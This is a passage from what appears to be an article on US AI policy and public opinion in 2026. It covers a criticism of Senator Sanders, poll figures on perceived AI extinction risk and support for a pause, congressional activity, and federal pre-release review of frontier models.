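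Bender and her co-authors criticise Sanders for a different reason. They think policymakers who "should know better" have fallen for the big technology companies' story. But that story would seem to work against the companies if it led Congress to ban superintelligence, their main project. Bender might answer that superintelligence is a fantasy, so banning it would not hurt the companies or affect their current products.

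In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The two groups differed more over a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted.

Congress did little in the autumn. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman demanding answers about OpenAI's security failures, and members of both parties proposed bills, but the House was in recess until November. The midterm elections on November 3 were a poor test of opinion on extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, and in several major races the debate about AI was about data centres. In November, TVW still described federal policy as a voluntary partnership in which developers let intelligence agencies examine their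 frontier models before release. It said this existed alongside executive orders that limit what the states may regulate.
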